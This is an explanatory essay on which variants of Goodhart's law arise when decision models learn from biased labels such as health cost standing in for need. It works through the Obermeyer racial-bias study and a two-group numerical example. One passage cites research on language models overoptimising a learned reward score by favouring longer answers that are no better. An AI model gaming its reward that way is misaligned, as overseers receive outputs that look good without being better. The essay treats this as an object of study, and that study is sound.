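# Which variants of Goodhart's law occur when predictive decision models learn from biased labels

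## What a biased label is, and the four variants of Goodhart's law

A predictive decision model is a statistical model that estimates an outcome for a person or place from records of earlier cases, to help an organisation decide what to do. Hospitals use such models to choose patients for extra care, courts to judge whether a defendant is likely to offend again, and banks to decide on loans. The recorded outcome is often a stand-in for what the organisation cares about. Health spending stands in for medical need because an insurer records every bill but doesn't record need. Arrests stand in for offending because the police don't know about every offence.

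Goodhart's law, which takes its name from a 1970s remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Later writers split the law into four variants according to what causes the breakdown: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A model that learns from a stand-in looks like an obvious candidate for the law, but which variant it falls under is less clear, because ordinary prediction is a fairly mild kind of optimisation and some variants may need a stronger one.

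### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a hospital wants to find patients who would benefit from a nurse to coordinate their care. It starts with data on several thousand former patients. For each patient, it has a set of features (age, diagnoses, previous admissions) and one recorded outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the label. A fitting algorithm searches for the function of the features that comes closest, on average, to the labels. The hospital then applies that function to a new patient, whose outcome is not yet known, to get a risk score, which is a prediction of that patient's label. It assigns a nurse to patients who score above a cut-off.

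Researchers call this supervised prediction because each past case comes with a label that is treated as the correct answer. The approach is appealing partly because statistical models have predicted better than human experts in past research, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) recounts. But only the fitting step is prediction. The cut-off and the nurse are decisions, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) criticises most work on fairness for conflating predictions with decisions. Fitting aims only to predict the label accurately, and a model can do that while the decisions go badly wrong.

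G is the goal, or what the decision-maker cares about, and M is the proxy label, or the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls the difference M − G the discrepancy, where both are on the same scale. A sick person who cannot get to a doctor has low spending and high need, so the discrepancy is negative. It is also negative for an offender whom the police never catch.

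*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a case in which Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked for the items in electronic medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Several of the best predictors made no medical sense, including an accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. The records identified strokes by a billing code, which patients received only if they had access to care, went to a doctor and got the right tests, so the model had largely found people who use a lot of health care.

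Label bias is a discrepancy between the label and the true outcome that varies systematically with a person's group, place or circumstances. In the stroke data, it depended on who had insurance, who could take time off work and whose symptoms doctors took seriously. Random typing errors in the billing codes would have been a much smaller problem, because they would have affected everybody alike. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use the term more broadly, for any training on a proxy of the true outcome, but their example is also systematic, since where the police patrol affects who ends up with a criminal record. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives a systematic example from health care, where medical costs understate how ill black patients are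 because those patients receive worse care.

A little arithmetic separates label bias from ordinary inaccuracy:

risk score − G = (risk score − M) + (M − G)

The bracket containing the risk score is prediction error, which more cases or a better algorithm will usually reduce. The discrepancy M − G does not involve the model, so these changes don't reduce it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, states that "a poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data." A hospital can also test its model on new patients and find excellent accuracy without learning anything about the discrepancy, because the test compares the score with M.

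### Goodhart's remark and the 2018 definition

Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...", as quoted in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). It comes from Goodhart's paper on British monetary management in the proceedings of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the proceedings in 1976 and lists the paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. Goodhart advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. Economists there had an equation for how much money the public would want to hold, measured by £M3, a broad total made up largely of bank deposits. The equation broke down in the early 1970s, and Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the experience left him unwilling to recommend rigid monetary targets.

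The British government set a target for £M3 anyway. When it lifted a control on the banks in June 1980, business that the banks had moved out of the control's reach returned to deposits. £M3 rose by nearly 5 per cent in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. Nominal incomes, which the target was meant to restrain, did not surge to match in the years that followed. Most people now know the law in a looser form, which Thomas and Uminsky credit to Marilyn Strathern in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

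Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect more precisely, as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and his contemporaries originally discussed, so the four variants are better read as a classification of related failures than as an interpretation of the 1975 paper.

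The word "causes" matters in that definition because a label can be badly biased before anybody acts on it. If a hospital files its spending records and never uses them, it has a poor measure of need but no Goodhart effect, because there is no optimisation pressure. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process pushes towards high values of the proxy, and none of the four variants can occur without it.

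### The four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant call the party that chooses the proxy and acts on it the regulator. For a risk score, the regulator is the hospital, court or bank. In their basic model, each possible state s has a goal value G(s), which the regulator cannot act on directly, and a proxy value M(s), which it can. The regulator picks a number c and admits every state with M(s) ≥ c. In a risk-score programme, the states are patients and c is the cut-off, but the programme ranks patients by a prediction of M because the label itself is not yet available.

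**Regressional Goodhart.** Selecting for a proxy also selects for its discrepancy from the goal. The simple model is

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

where the last term is noise with mean μ and variance σ². A case can get a high M through a high G, through a lot of noise, or through some of both, so the cases with the highest M have on average more than their share of noise. Suppose need and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. A patient whose M lies 10 points above the average then has a G only 5 points above the average, in expectation. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

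The patient with the higher M is still more likely to have the higher G, so "collapse" overstates what happens here. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses the same model and finds only a very weak form of the law when the discrepancy is normally distributed. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous discrepancies are more common than enormous needs, and the correlation between M and G becomes negative among the top values of M. The simple model also assumes that noise is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) set out to drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

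Biased labels have a closer match in a less famous part of the taxonomy, which Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause:

M ~ normal(X + G, σ²)

In this case, the goal and another factor, X, both raise the metric M, and the regulator has overlooked X. Access to care would be such a factor when the metric is health spending. If X is distributed like the error that the regulator already assumed, selecting on M makes regressional Goodhart worse. If X is distributed differently or acts nonlinearly, the result is extremal Goodhart. Neither outcome counts as causal Goodhart on their account, even though the regulator's mistake was about causes.

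**Extremal Goodhart.** Selection reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The simple model has a break at some value a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

A regulator who has only watched cases below a will learn the offset x and apply it above a, where the right offset is y. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, and give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. They use "model insufficiency" for cases where the relation is the same everywhere but the regulator has learned an oversimplified version of it, for instance by fitting a straight line to a curve that is nearly straight in the observed range. Selection then moves towards the part where the curve bends. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of the taxonomy by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates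 the extremal variant with height as a proxy for basketball ability. Tall people tend to be better at the game, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

**Causal Goodhart.** The regulator's own intervention breaks the relation between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant draw the line between this variant and the regressional and extremal ones by what the regulator does. Selection means choosing among existing cases by score without changing them, and selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. An intervention changes the cases, or the process that generates their labels, and causal Goodhart requires one. Their models differ in where the regulator intervenes:

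- On a shared cause of goal and metric. Scores on two tests correlate partly because some students are good at tests in general. A teacher who drills everyone in test-taking raises both scores and weakens the correlation that remains.
- On an intermediary between goal and metric. Need leads to doctor's visits, and visits lead to spending. If an insurer fixed the number of visits at two per person, spending would no longer carry any information about need.
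- On the metric itself. A teacher changes the grades, and the grades stop measuring what anybody learned.

The relation can break in this way even when the regulator understood it perfectly. For example, someone with an accurate model of wind speeds can make it inaccurate by building enough windmills to slow the wind.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. Its example is answer length. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers are long, so the learned score comes to reward length, and selecting by that score yields longer answers that are no better. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 definitions, however, picking the longest of a fixed set of answers is selection, so the failure would not be causal. If every non-causal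 correlation made a failure causal, nearly every risk score trained on biased labels such as spending or arrests would qualify as causal Goodhart before anyone had acted on it. The 2018 definitions are easier to apply to a documented case, because one can usually find out whether the regulator changed anything.

**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when another agent, whose aims differ from the regulator's, breaks the relation between metric and goal. In MIRI's example, an aspiring professional basketball player lies about his height. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's metric as M = G + X and let the agent select for cases where both X and something the agent wants are high. When the regulator later selects on M, it admits cases that serve the agent. In another group of models, the regulator creates the problem by paying for the metric, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial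 officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The agent's methods can be regressional, extremal or causal in form, so this variant differs from the others in who acts. For example, the teacher who changes grades is a case of causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but of adversarial Goodhart if somebody else sets the teacher's targets.

Goodhart's own recent work on prediction belongs here. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that a statistician has clean training data and that future applicants, who know the model, alter their features at a cost to raise their predicted outcome. The labels are sound and the problem arises later, in the inputs, so it differs from the problem of a label that misrepresented people from the start.

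Most studies of label bias do not use this taxonomy. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), for example, list measurement, validity and causal diagrams among the keywords of *Ground(less) Truth*. Thomas and Uminsky summarise the four variants but discuss strokes and arrests without assigning them to any. Classifying such a study under a variant is therefore an inference from the definitions, and its authors might disagree.

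### Where optimisation pressure enters

Supervised prediction has three places where something pushes on a proxy, and people tend to mix them up.

*Fitting the model.* Training searches for the parameters that minimise a loss function, usually some average distance between predictions and labels. Thomas and Uminsky correctly conclude from this that in deep learning a measure is the target by definition. Here the target is closeness to M rather than a high value of M, and training doesn't change any patient's spending. At this stage, error on past cases is a proxy for error on new ones. Reducing it too far causes overfitting, where the model memorises quirks of the past cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* counts overfitting as an instance of the law.

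Fitting also changes what the discrepancy looks like by the time anybody selects on it. A well-fitted score is close to the average label among people with the same features x, and that average splits in two:

E[M | x] = E[G | x] + E[M − G | x]

If the discrepancy is noise unrelated to the features, the last term is the same for everyone and doesn't affect the ranking. But it varies from person to person and affects the ranking if the discrepancy is correlated with neighbourhood or insurance and the features reveal either. Fitting therefore averages out much of the random noise in the simple regressional model but keeps the label bias.

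*Selecting by score.* Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model applies most directly to the cut-off c. Selection pressure increases as fewer cases get through, so admitting the top hundredth of patients is much stronger selection than admitting the top half. However strict the cut-off, the hospital can only choose among the patients it has and can't search for hypothetical patients with higher scores.

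*Retraining on data that the decisions produced.* An organisation that keeps a model in use will eventually refit it on newer cases, whose labels have been shaped by the organisation's own decisions. A bank, for example, sees repayment only from the people it lent to. Labels recorded only for people who received a particular decision are called selective labels, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* warns that there is no guarantee of how a model will extrapolate to the people nobody observed. The decision may also change the outcome that the model was meant to predict. A patient who gets the nurse may stay out of hospital and cost less, and the next version of the model will then treat her as someone who never needed a nurse. The nurse could not have affected the labels used in the first round of selection, because they predate the programme, but she can affect every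 label recorded after that. An intervention, which causal Goodhart requires, can first enter the training data through these later labels.

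## The view that a biased label is a measurement error: health cost as a stand-in for need

The argument against calling label bias a Goodhart effect is that optimisation didn't cause it. If spending was already a poor guide to some patients' needs before anyone acted on a score, the hospital simply measured the wrong thing.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer, who have done much of the work on biased health labels, describe the problem as one of measurement. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), they set aside the usual worries about causality and stability and write that in health data "neither y nor x is measured perfectly", where y is the label and x the features. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), they call the prediction of mismeasured proxies a mechanism of bias that is distinct from others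 in the literature and harder to detect. The conclusion that this mechanism therefore falls outside Goodhart's law is an inference from the 2018 definition.

### What predicts a recorded stroke

The stroke example that Thomas and Uminsky retell comes from the 2017 paper by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who used logistic regression to predict strokes from medical records. Logistic regression is a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The top predictors included a previous stroke and cardiovascular disease, which any doctor would expect, but also sinusitis, an injury, a breast lump and a colonoscopy.

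The unexpected predictors all involve going to a doctor. Many people with blocked sinuses never see a doctor about them, so a record of sinusitis identifies those who do. A colonoscopy is often a screening test, and the people who get screened are mostly those who keep their appointments. Whether a stroke is recorded depends on the same habits, since someone who stays home when their arm goes weak for an hour has no stroke on record.

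The features matter here as much as the label does. If the hospital had taken the same biological measurements from everybody on a fixed schedule, it would have been harder to predict from them who uses health care. But diagnoses and procedures, like strokes, are recorded when patients use care, so the errors in the features and the label are correlated, and the regression picks up that correlation. An injury or an infection may directly raise the risk of a stroke a little, so the list can't show how much of each association comes from use of care, although the associations with a breast lump and a colonoscopy are much harder to explain by biology.

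The 2017 paper warns that machine learning can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgement. If doctors tend to miss strokes in a certain kind of patient, a model trained on their diagnoses learns that such patients rarely have strokes. A hospital that uses the model to decide whom to scan will then miss more of these patients' strokes. The model learns the error during training, but the error is magnified only when the hospital acts on the predictions.

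### Construct validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe this problem using two terms from the social sciences. A construct is something researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a defendant's risk of reoffending. An operationalisation is the observable quantity, or a formula built from such quantities, that stands in for the construct. They correspond closely to the goal G and the proxy label M. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in research on algorithmic fairness come directly from mismatches between the two, and that people miss these mismatches because they treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing.

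Their simplest example is height. If you measure someone many times with a decent ruler, the errors cancel out and the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging any number of profiles doesn't remove this error, so men look taller relative to women than they are. Label bias is this second kind of error.

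Social scientists also separate reliability (whether repeating a measurement gives the same result) from validity (whether it measures what it is meant to). Jacobs and Wallach illustrate unreliability with Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whom a model based on pupils' test scores rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Health spending is reliable, because an insurer can add up the same bills twice and get the same total. If spending is a poor measure of need, the problem is validity, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a matter of degree and divide into several tests.

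Content validity is the degree to which a measure covers what belongs to the construct and nothing else. Cost has poor content validity as a measure of need because it reflects a patient's access to care as well as her health. Arrests also have poor content validity as a measure of recidivism. COMPAS, a commercial score for defendants in the US justice system, defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out every crime that doesn't lead to an arrest, and it counts false arrests.

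Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and a bad measure can appear to have it. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that rely on arrests, which would hide the problem with relying on arrests. The Society of Actuaries' evaluation of the ten most widely used health care risk algorithms had a similar weakness, because it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

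Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts things that are related to the construct but were not used to build the measure. Testing it for a cost score means comparing the score with patients' health, not their later spending.

A measure lacks discriminant validity when it mistakenly captures another construct. Jacobs and Wallach see a sign of this in one widely used health score, because only 18 per cent of the patients it identified for extra care were black, despite large racial disparities in health. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample. The score therefore selected them at a higher rate than white patients, and an auditor who checked only the shares might have concluded that it favoured them. To see the bias, the auditor would also have to compare how ill the patients were.

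An analyst could run all of these tests on old records, with no cut-off, programme or decision involved. This is a good reason to treat label bias as a separate problem from Goodhart's law.

### The cost score and the care programme

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared that score with patients' health. The researchers had the scores, the patients' medical records, the algorithm's inputs and the outcome its developers trained it to predict. Outside researchers rarely get to see the last two for a commercial algorithm.

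The score decided who got into a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Health systems want to offer these places to the patients who would benefit most. Predicting how much the programme would help each patient is a difficult causal problem, so they assume that those with the greatest needs would benefit most. Developers then use cost to represent need, and the study mainly tests this second assumption.

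The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as black (11,929 patient-years) and 43,539 white patients (88,080 patient-years), where one patient-year is one patient's data for one calendar year. Their average age was about 51. All of them had insurance, 71.2 per cent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

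The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race, to predict total medical spending for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

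Obermeyer and colleagues measured need by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same scores. According to earlier trials and long-term studies, the difference in blood pressure would correspond to a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality, and the difference in blood sugar to a 30 per cent difference.

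The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. If black patients have less access to care, the count probably misses more of their illnesses, and the true gap could be larger. The laboratory results partly protect against this, although patients also have to see a clinician to get a blood test.

The score looked fine when the team compared it with cost. They used a standard called calibration, which requires patients with the same score R to have the same average outcome Y whatever their race:

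E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, black]

The equation roughly holds when Y is the following year's cost. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The equation fails when Y is health. If cost M and need G were on a common scale, the average discrepancy M − G at any given score would be lower for black patients, because average M is about the same for both groups while average G is higher for black patients. The fault therefore lies in using cost as the label for need. Because prediction error barely differs by race, an audit that compared scores only with cost would have passed the algorithm.

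The team then simulated the programme's list without the health gap. At the 97th percentile, they took a white patient above the cut-off and a black patient below it, and swapped them if the black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, and the same procedure raised it at every cut-off above the 50th percentile.

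The 46.5 per cent figure is idealised because the swaps use the health that patients turned out to have, which nobody could know at enrolment. When the team trained its own model to predict chronic conditions, the top group was 26.7 per cent black. The simulation also estimates only who would be on the list, not how much healthier anybody would have become.

Doctors had a say for most referred patients but corrected little of the error. Of the patients in the sample, 1.3 per cent enrolled, and 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled were black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rates, 18.3 per cent would have been black. The difference is well within what chance would produce.

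The manufacturer found the same pattern when it repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in black patients than in white patients with the same scores.

By industry estimates, health systems and insurers in 2019 applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. That estimate doesn't show how many of the tools still rank patients by predicted cost. The manufacturer began working with the researchers on a different label, so this product may have changed. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a set of lecture slides for an MIT economics course, covers the study, which remains a standard teaching case, but its use in teaching isn't evidence of current practice in hospitals.

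### Why equal need produced unequal spending

Black patients in the sample cost $8,442 a year on average, about 12 per cent more than the $7,540 for white patients. But they had 1.90 active chronic conditions on average, about 58 per cent more than the 1.20 for white patients. The difference in spending was much smaller than the difference in illness would suggest.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of chronic conditions and found that black patients cost $1,801 a year less. When they compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for outpatient specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This looks like the result of late treatment, since dialysis is for kidneys that have largely failed, although the spending figures alone aren't enough to prove it.

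Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. The team draws on earlier research for two other kinds of explanation. The first is poverty, which can keep insured people away from doctors. They may live far from a clinic, lack transport, be unable to leave a job or children for an appointment, or not know that a symptom needs attention. Because poverty and race are correlated in the United States, these obstacles affect black patients more.

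The other explanation is that race affects care directly. One trial randomly assigned black patients to a black or a white primary care provider, and those with a black provider took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Other studies have found that doctors perceive black patients differently, for example in how much pain they can tolerate. Black patients also trust the health system less. Some researchers trace this to the Tuskegee study, in which the US government left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The 2019 data can't show how much of the $1,801 is due to each cause. This hardly matters for the score, because any of them would lower the label without lowering the need, and so, as the team puts it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

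### Whether the evidence fits the measurement view

Two findings support the view that the label was wrong to begin with. The health gap runs through the whole range of scores, including patients far below the 55th percentile, whom the hospital neither referred nor enrolled on the basis of the score. If selecting patients had damaged the relation between cost and need, one would expect the damage to be concentrated near the cut-offs or among people the programme reached. The spending gap also appears when one compares cost directly with illness, without using the score.

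The programme itself is also an unlikely cause. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect on patients' health in the same year, which would have spoiled their comparison. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm on national data, so one hospital's enrolments probably had little effect on its labels. Other hospitals' programmes may have affected some of those labels. But if they enrolled as few patients as this hospital's programme did, they are unlikely to explain a difference of $1,801 per patient.

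The score also worked at the top of its range, where it found very ill patients of both races. Those at the 97th percentile had around four or five chronic conditions, compared with an average of between one and two across the whole sample. But a black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

A wrong label keeps patients out of a programme only when someone uses the predicted score to select them. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one has a predicted cost of $8,000 and the other, who has trouble getting to a clinic, has a predicted cost of $6,200. Until someone sets a cut-off, the difference is only an inaccuracy in the predictions. If the hospital sets the cut-off at $7,000, the first patient gets a nurse and the second doesn't.

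The harm does require somebody to use the measure, but people can use a bad measure without optimising anything. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month period, so somebody who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. Officials applied a formula to a bad number without ranking claimants or searching for high incomes, so "measurement error" fully describes the problem.

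Unlike the benefit formula, the care programme applies optimisation pressure, because places are scarce and the hospital fills them from the top of a ranking. A patient's chance of a place depends on the errors in other patients' labels as well as her own, since someone whose spending overstates his need can push her below the cutoff. So the measurement view explains well why the label is wrong, but it doesn't fully explain how the programme selects its patients.

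Some of the disagreement is also about how broadly to define validity. Jacobs and Wallach include the consequences of using a measurement, such as its effects on society, when assessing its validity. Anyone who accepts that broad definition can count the exclusion of sicker patients as a measurement failure without denying that a ranking produced it.

Another weakness of the measurement view is its claim that the label was wrong "before anyone optimised it". A label can be wrong before the regulator uses it because somebody else was already optimising it. Heights on dating websites, for example, are probably wrong because people wanted to attract dates, and a researcher who downloads the profiles years later inherits that error. Medical bills also come from organisations with money at stake. The 2019 study gives no sign that the racial gap arose this way, and its explanations concern access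 and treatment. But in other cases one would have to check how the label was produced before ruling out Goodhart's law.

### Whether the regressional variant deserves the name

Even if selection is what excludes people, Goodhart's law may not be involved. Selection without any intervention can produce only the regressional and extremal variants, and some people doubt that the regressional variant belongs in the taxonomy. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about an earlier version of the classification by Garrabrant, makes this objection with the basketball example. A coach who picks players by height alone won't get the best player, because height and ability are imperfectly correlated. But using height to pick players doesn't make it a worse guide to ability than it was before. If a random seven-footer is still better on average than a random man of 6 feet 3 inches, the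 relationship between height and ability hasn't collapsed.

The post gives four possible definitions of a Goodhart effect. The right-hand column contains verdicts on the cost score, inferred from the 2019 results.

| A Goodhart effect occurs when... | Does the cost score count? |
|---|---|
| a measure becomes a target and ceases to be a good measure | No. Cost understated black patients' needs before anyone selected on it. |
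| a statistical regularity collapses under pressure for control | No. High scorers were still much more ill than average. |
| someone optimises for a goal through an imperfect proxy and often fails | Yes, but so does almost any decision made on imperfect information. |
| the same happens, and the failure goes beyond the error that the imperfect correlation makes unavoidable | Arguable. |

The post's author favours the last definition because they take "Goodhart" to imply that something unexpected has gone wrong. Under that definition, selecting on a label with random errors would not qualify, since a regulator who knows the correlation knows roughly how often to expect errors. The cost score is harder to classify. Given only cost data, a hospital can't do much better than rank patients by cost, so one could call the resulting errors unavoidable. But a hospital that assumed the errors were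 random would have expected them to fall evenly on all patients, and would have been surprised to find them falling on black patients.

Regressional selection does weaken a relationship in a technical sense, because restricting a variable's range usually lowers its correlation with other variables. If a coach looks only at men over seven feet tall, height will explain little of the difference in their ability, because they are all about the same height. The post mentions this effect, but its author doubts that it is what the taxonomy means. The author is more sympathetic to the idea that people underestimate how much two closely correlated quantities diverge at the extremes, where the top case on one is rarely the top case on the other. The author would accept "regressional Goodhart" as a sensible term if it meant that selection at the extremes loses more than one would naively expect.

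Manheim replied to the post, agreeing that the adversarial variant was less clear than the others and saying that the 2018 paper had drawn the connection with diverging extremes more explicitly. He referred the author to his later writing on selection for the difference between the regressional and extremal variants, but he didn't argue in the reply that regressional effects should be called Goodhart's law.

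The objection is historically correct. The equation for £M3 broke down after years of working tolerably well, and nothing like that happened to the relation between cost and need in the hospital data. But Manheim and Garrabrant had already conceded that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed, so the objection is mainly about terminology. Their 2018 taxonomy doesn't require a collapse for the regressional variant. A reader who does require one should treat a cost score in its first round of use as a measurement error followed by a bad decision.

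## The view that selecting on a biased label is regressional Goodhart

If two patients are equally ill but one has a larger bill because she happened to see an expensive specialist, she is at least as likely as the other to clear any cost cut-off a hospital sets. The same holds for every such pair, so the hospital will tend to admit patients whose costs overstate their need, which is regressional Goodhart. On this view, anyone who selects the people ranked highest by an imperfect label gets this effect, however carefully they chose the label.

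Nobody has to intervene or cheat for this to happen, and the discrepancies can follow any distribution. But the argument assumes that the discrepancy is unrelated to need. If the sickest patients also had the most trouble getting care, patients with high costs would tend to have high need and therefore low discrepancies. The admitted patients could then have a lower average discrepancy than everyone else.

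Manheim and Garrabrant also call the effect "tails come apart", after Lewis's (2015) essay on extreme cases, *Why the tails come apart*. Lewis notes that the average NBA basketball player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league.

### How much of a high label is noise

If need and noise are independent and normally distributed in the simple regressional model, M = G + noise, the expected need of a patient with a given label follows in three steps.

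1. Because the noise is unrelated to need, the covariance of G and M is just Var(G). The variance of M is Var(G) + Var(noise).
2. The straight line that best predicts G from M has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of M, which is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(noise)).
3. The part of G that this line fails to predict is uncorrelated with M. For normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so the unpredicted part averages zero at every value of M.

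The result is the shrinkage formula:

E[G given M] = E[G] + (M − E[M]) × Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(noise))

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so a patient's expected need is closer to the average than her label is. If need accounts for three quarters of the variance in the label, a patient whose label is 8 points above average has an expected need 6 points above average, and the other 2 points are noise.

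*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves the same formula for a normally distributed goal. The formula is exact when the noise is also normal, and approximate when the noise has another distribution but stays within a narrow range. The paper interprets the fraction as describing how selection pressure is divided between the goal and the noise, in proportion to their variances.

Since the fraction is never negative, expected need keeps rising with the label. A hospital that tightens its cut-off gets a needier group of patients, although their need falls further short of their costs. Regressional Goodhart of this simple kind therefore can't make stricter selection counterproductive. In the paper's own experiments, the goal eventually fell as the proxy rose, so the paper considers other explanations for that result.

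This reassuring result depends on the assumption of normal distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses a case where the goal has a ceiling and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail than a normal one. Past a certain cut-off, stricter selection raises M but not G. Under the paper's rough rule for thick-tailed discrepancies in general, even a correlation of 0.9 between goal and measure justifies selecting no more strictly than about the top half. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

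Health spending has a thick tail. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that one per cent of people in the United States account for almost a quarter of each year's total. But the rule depends on the tail of the discrepancy, and a spending total doesn't show how much of a huge bill reflects need. The normal model is best treated as an illustration of the mechanism, since nobody has shown that it describes real medical costs.

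### Adding a bias against one group

In the shrinkage formula, the whole discrepancy is noise that is equally likely to affect anyone. Label bias better fits the case Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where the overlooked factor X could be how easily a patient gets care.

An invented example with two groups shows what X does. It makes four assumptions:

- Need has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so the groups are equally ill.
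- In group A, recorded cost is need plus normal noise, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- In group B, recorded cost is the same sum minus 0.5, because these patients have more trouble getting care.
- The hospital applies one cut-off to everybody.

Costs are in the same units as need, and a negative cost is one below group A's average. Need and noise have equal variances, so the shrinkage fraction is one half.

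In group A, costs have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. If the hospital admits half the group, the cut-off is 0. The top half of a normal distribution averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, which is a cost of 1.13. Expected need is half of that, 0.56, so need falls short of cost by 0.56 on average.

To admit only 3 per cent of group A, the hospital must raise the cut-off to 2.66. Patients above that line have an average cost of 3.21 and an average need of 1.60, and the shortfall has grown to 1.60. Restricting the range also lowers the correlation between cost and need, from 0.71 in the whole group to 0.52 in the top half and 0.33 in the top 3 per cent, although the slope of need on cost stays at one half.

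For group B, the average cost is −0.5, so the formula gives:

Group A: E[G given M] = M/2

Group B: E[G given M] = (M + 0.5)/2 = M/2 + 0.25

At any given cost, group B's average need is 0.25 higher than group A's. The gap is half the bias because a group B patient can match a group A patient's cost through greater need or higher noise, and in this example the two contribute equally.

The hospital does much more damage through its admissions. With the cut-off at 0, it admits 50 per cent of group A and 36 per cent of group B, so B's admission rate is 0.72 times A's. With the cut-off at 2.66, it admits 3 per cent of A and 1.3 per cent of B, and the ratio falls to 0.42. A patient whose need is 2 standard deviations above average has a 25 per cent chance of clearing the stricter cut-off if she is in group A, and 12 per cent if she is in group B.

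The bias in the label stays at 0.5 and the difference in need at a given cost stays at 0.25; only the strictness of the selection changes. The ratio falls because a normal curve drops off proportionally faster further from its centre, so the same handicap removes a larger share of group B's places when selection is stricter. This is the best reason to describe the problem as Goodhart's law as well as measurement error. An auditor who measured only the need gap at each score would find the same gap in a lenient programme and a strict one, and would miss that the strict one excludes group B far more heavily.

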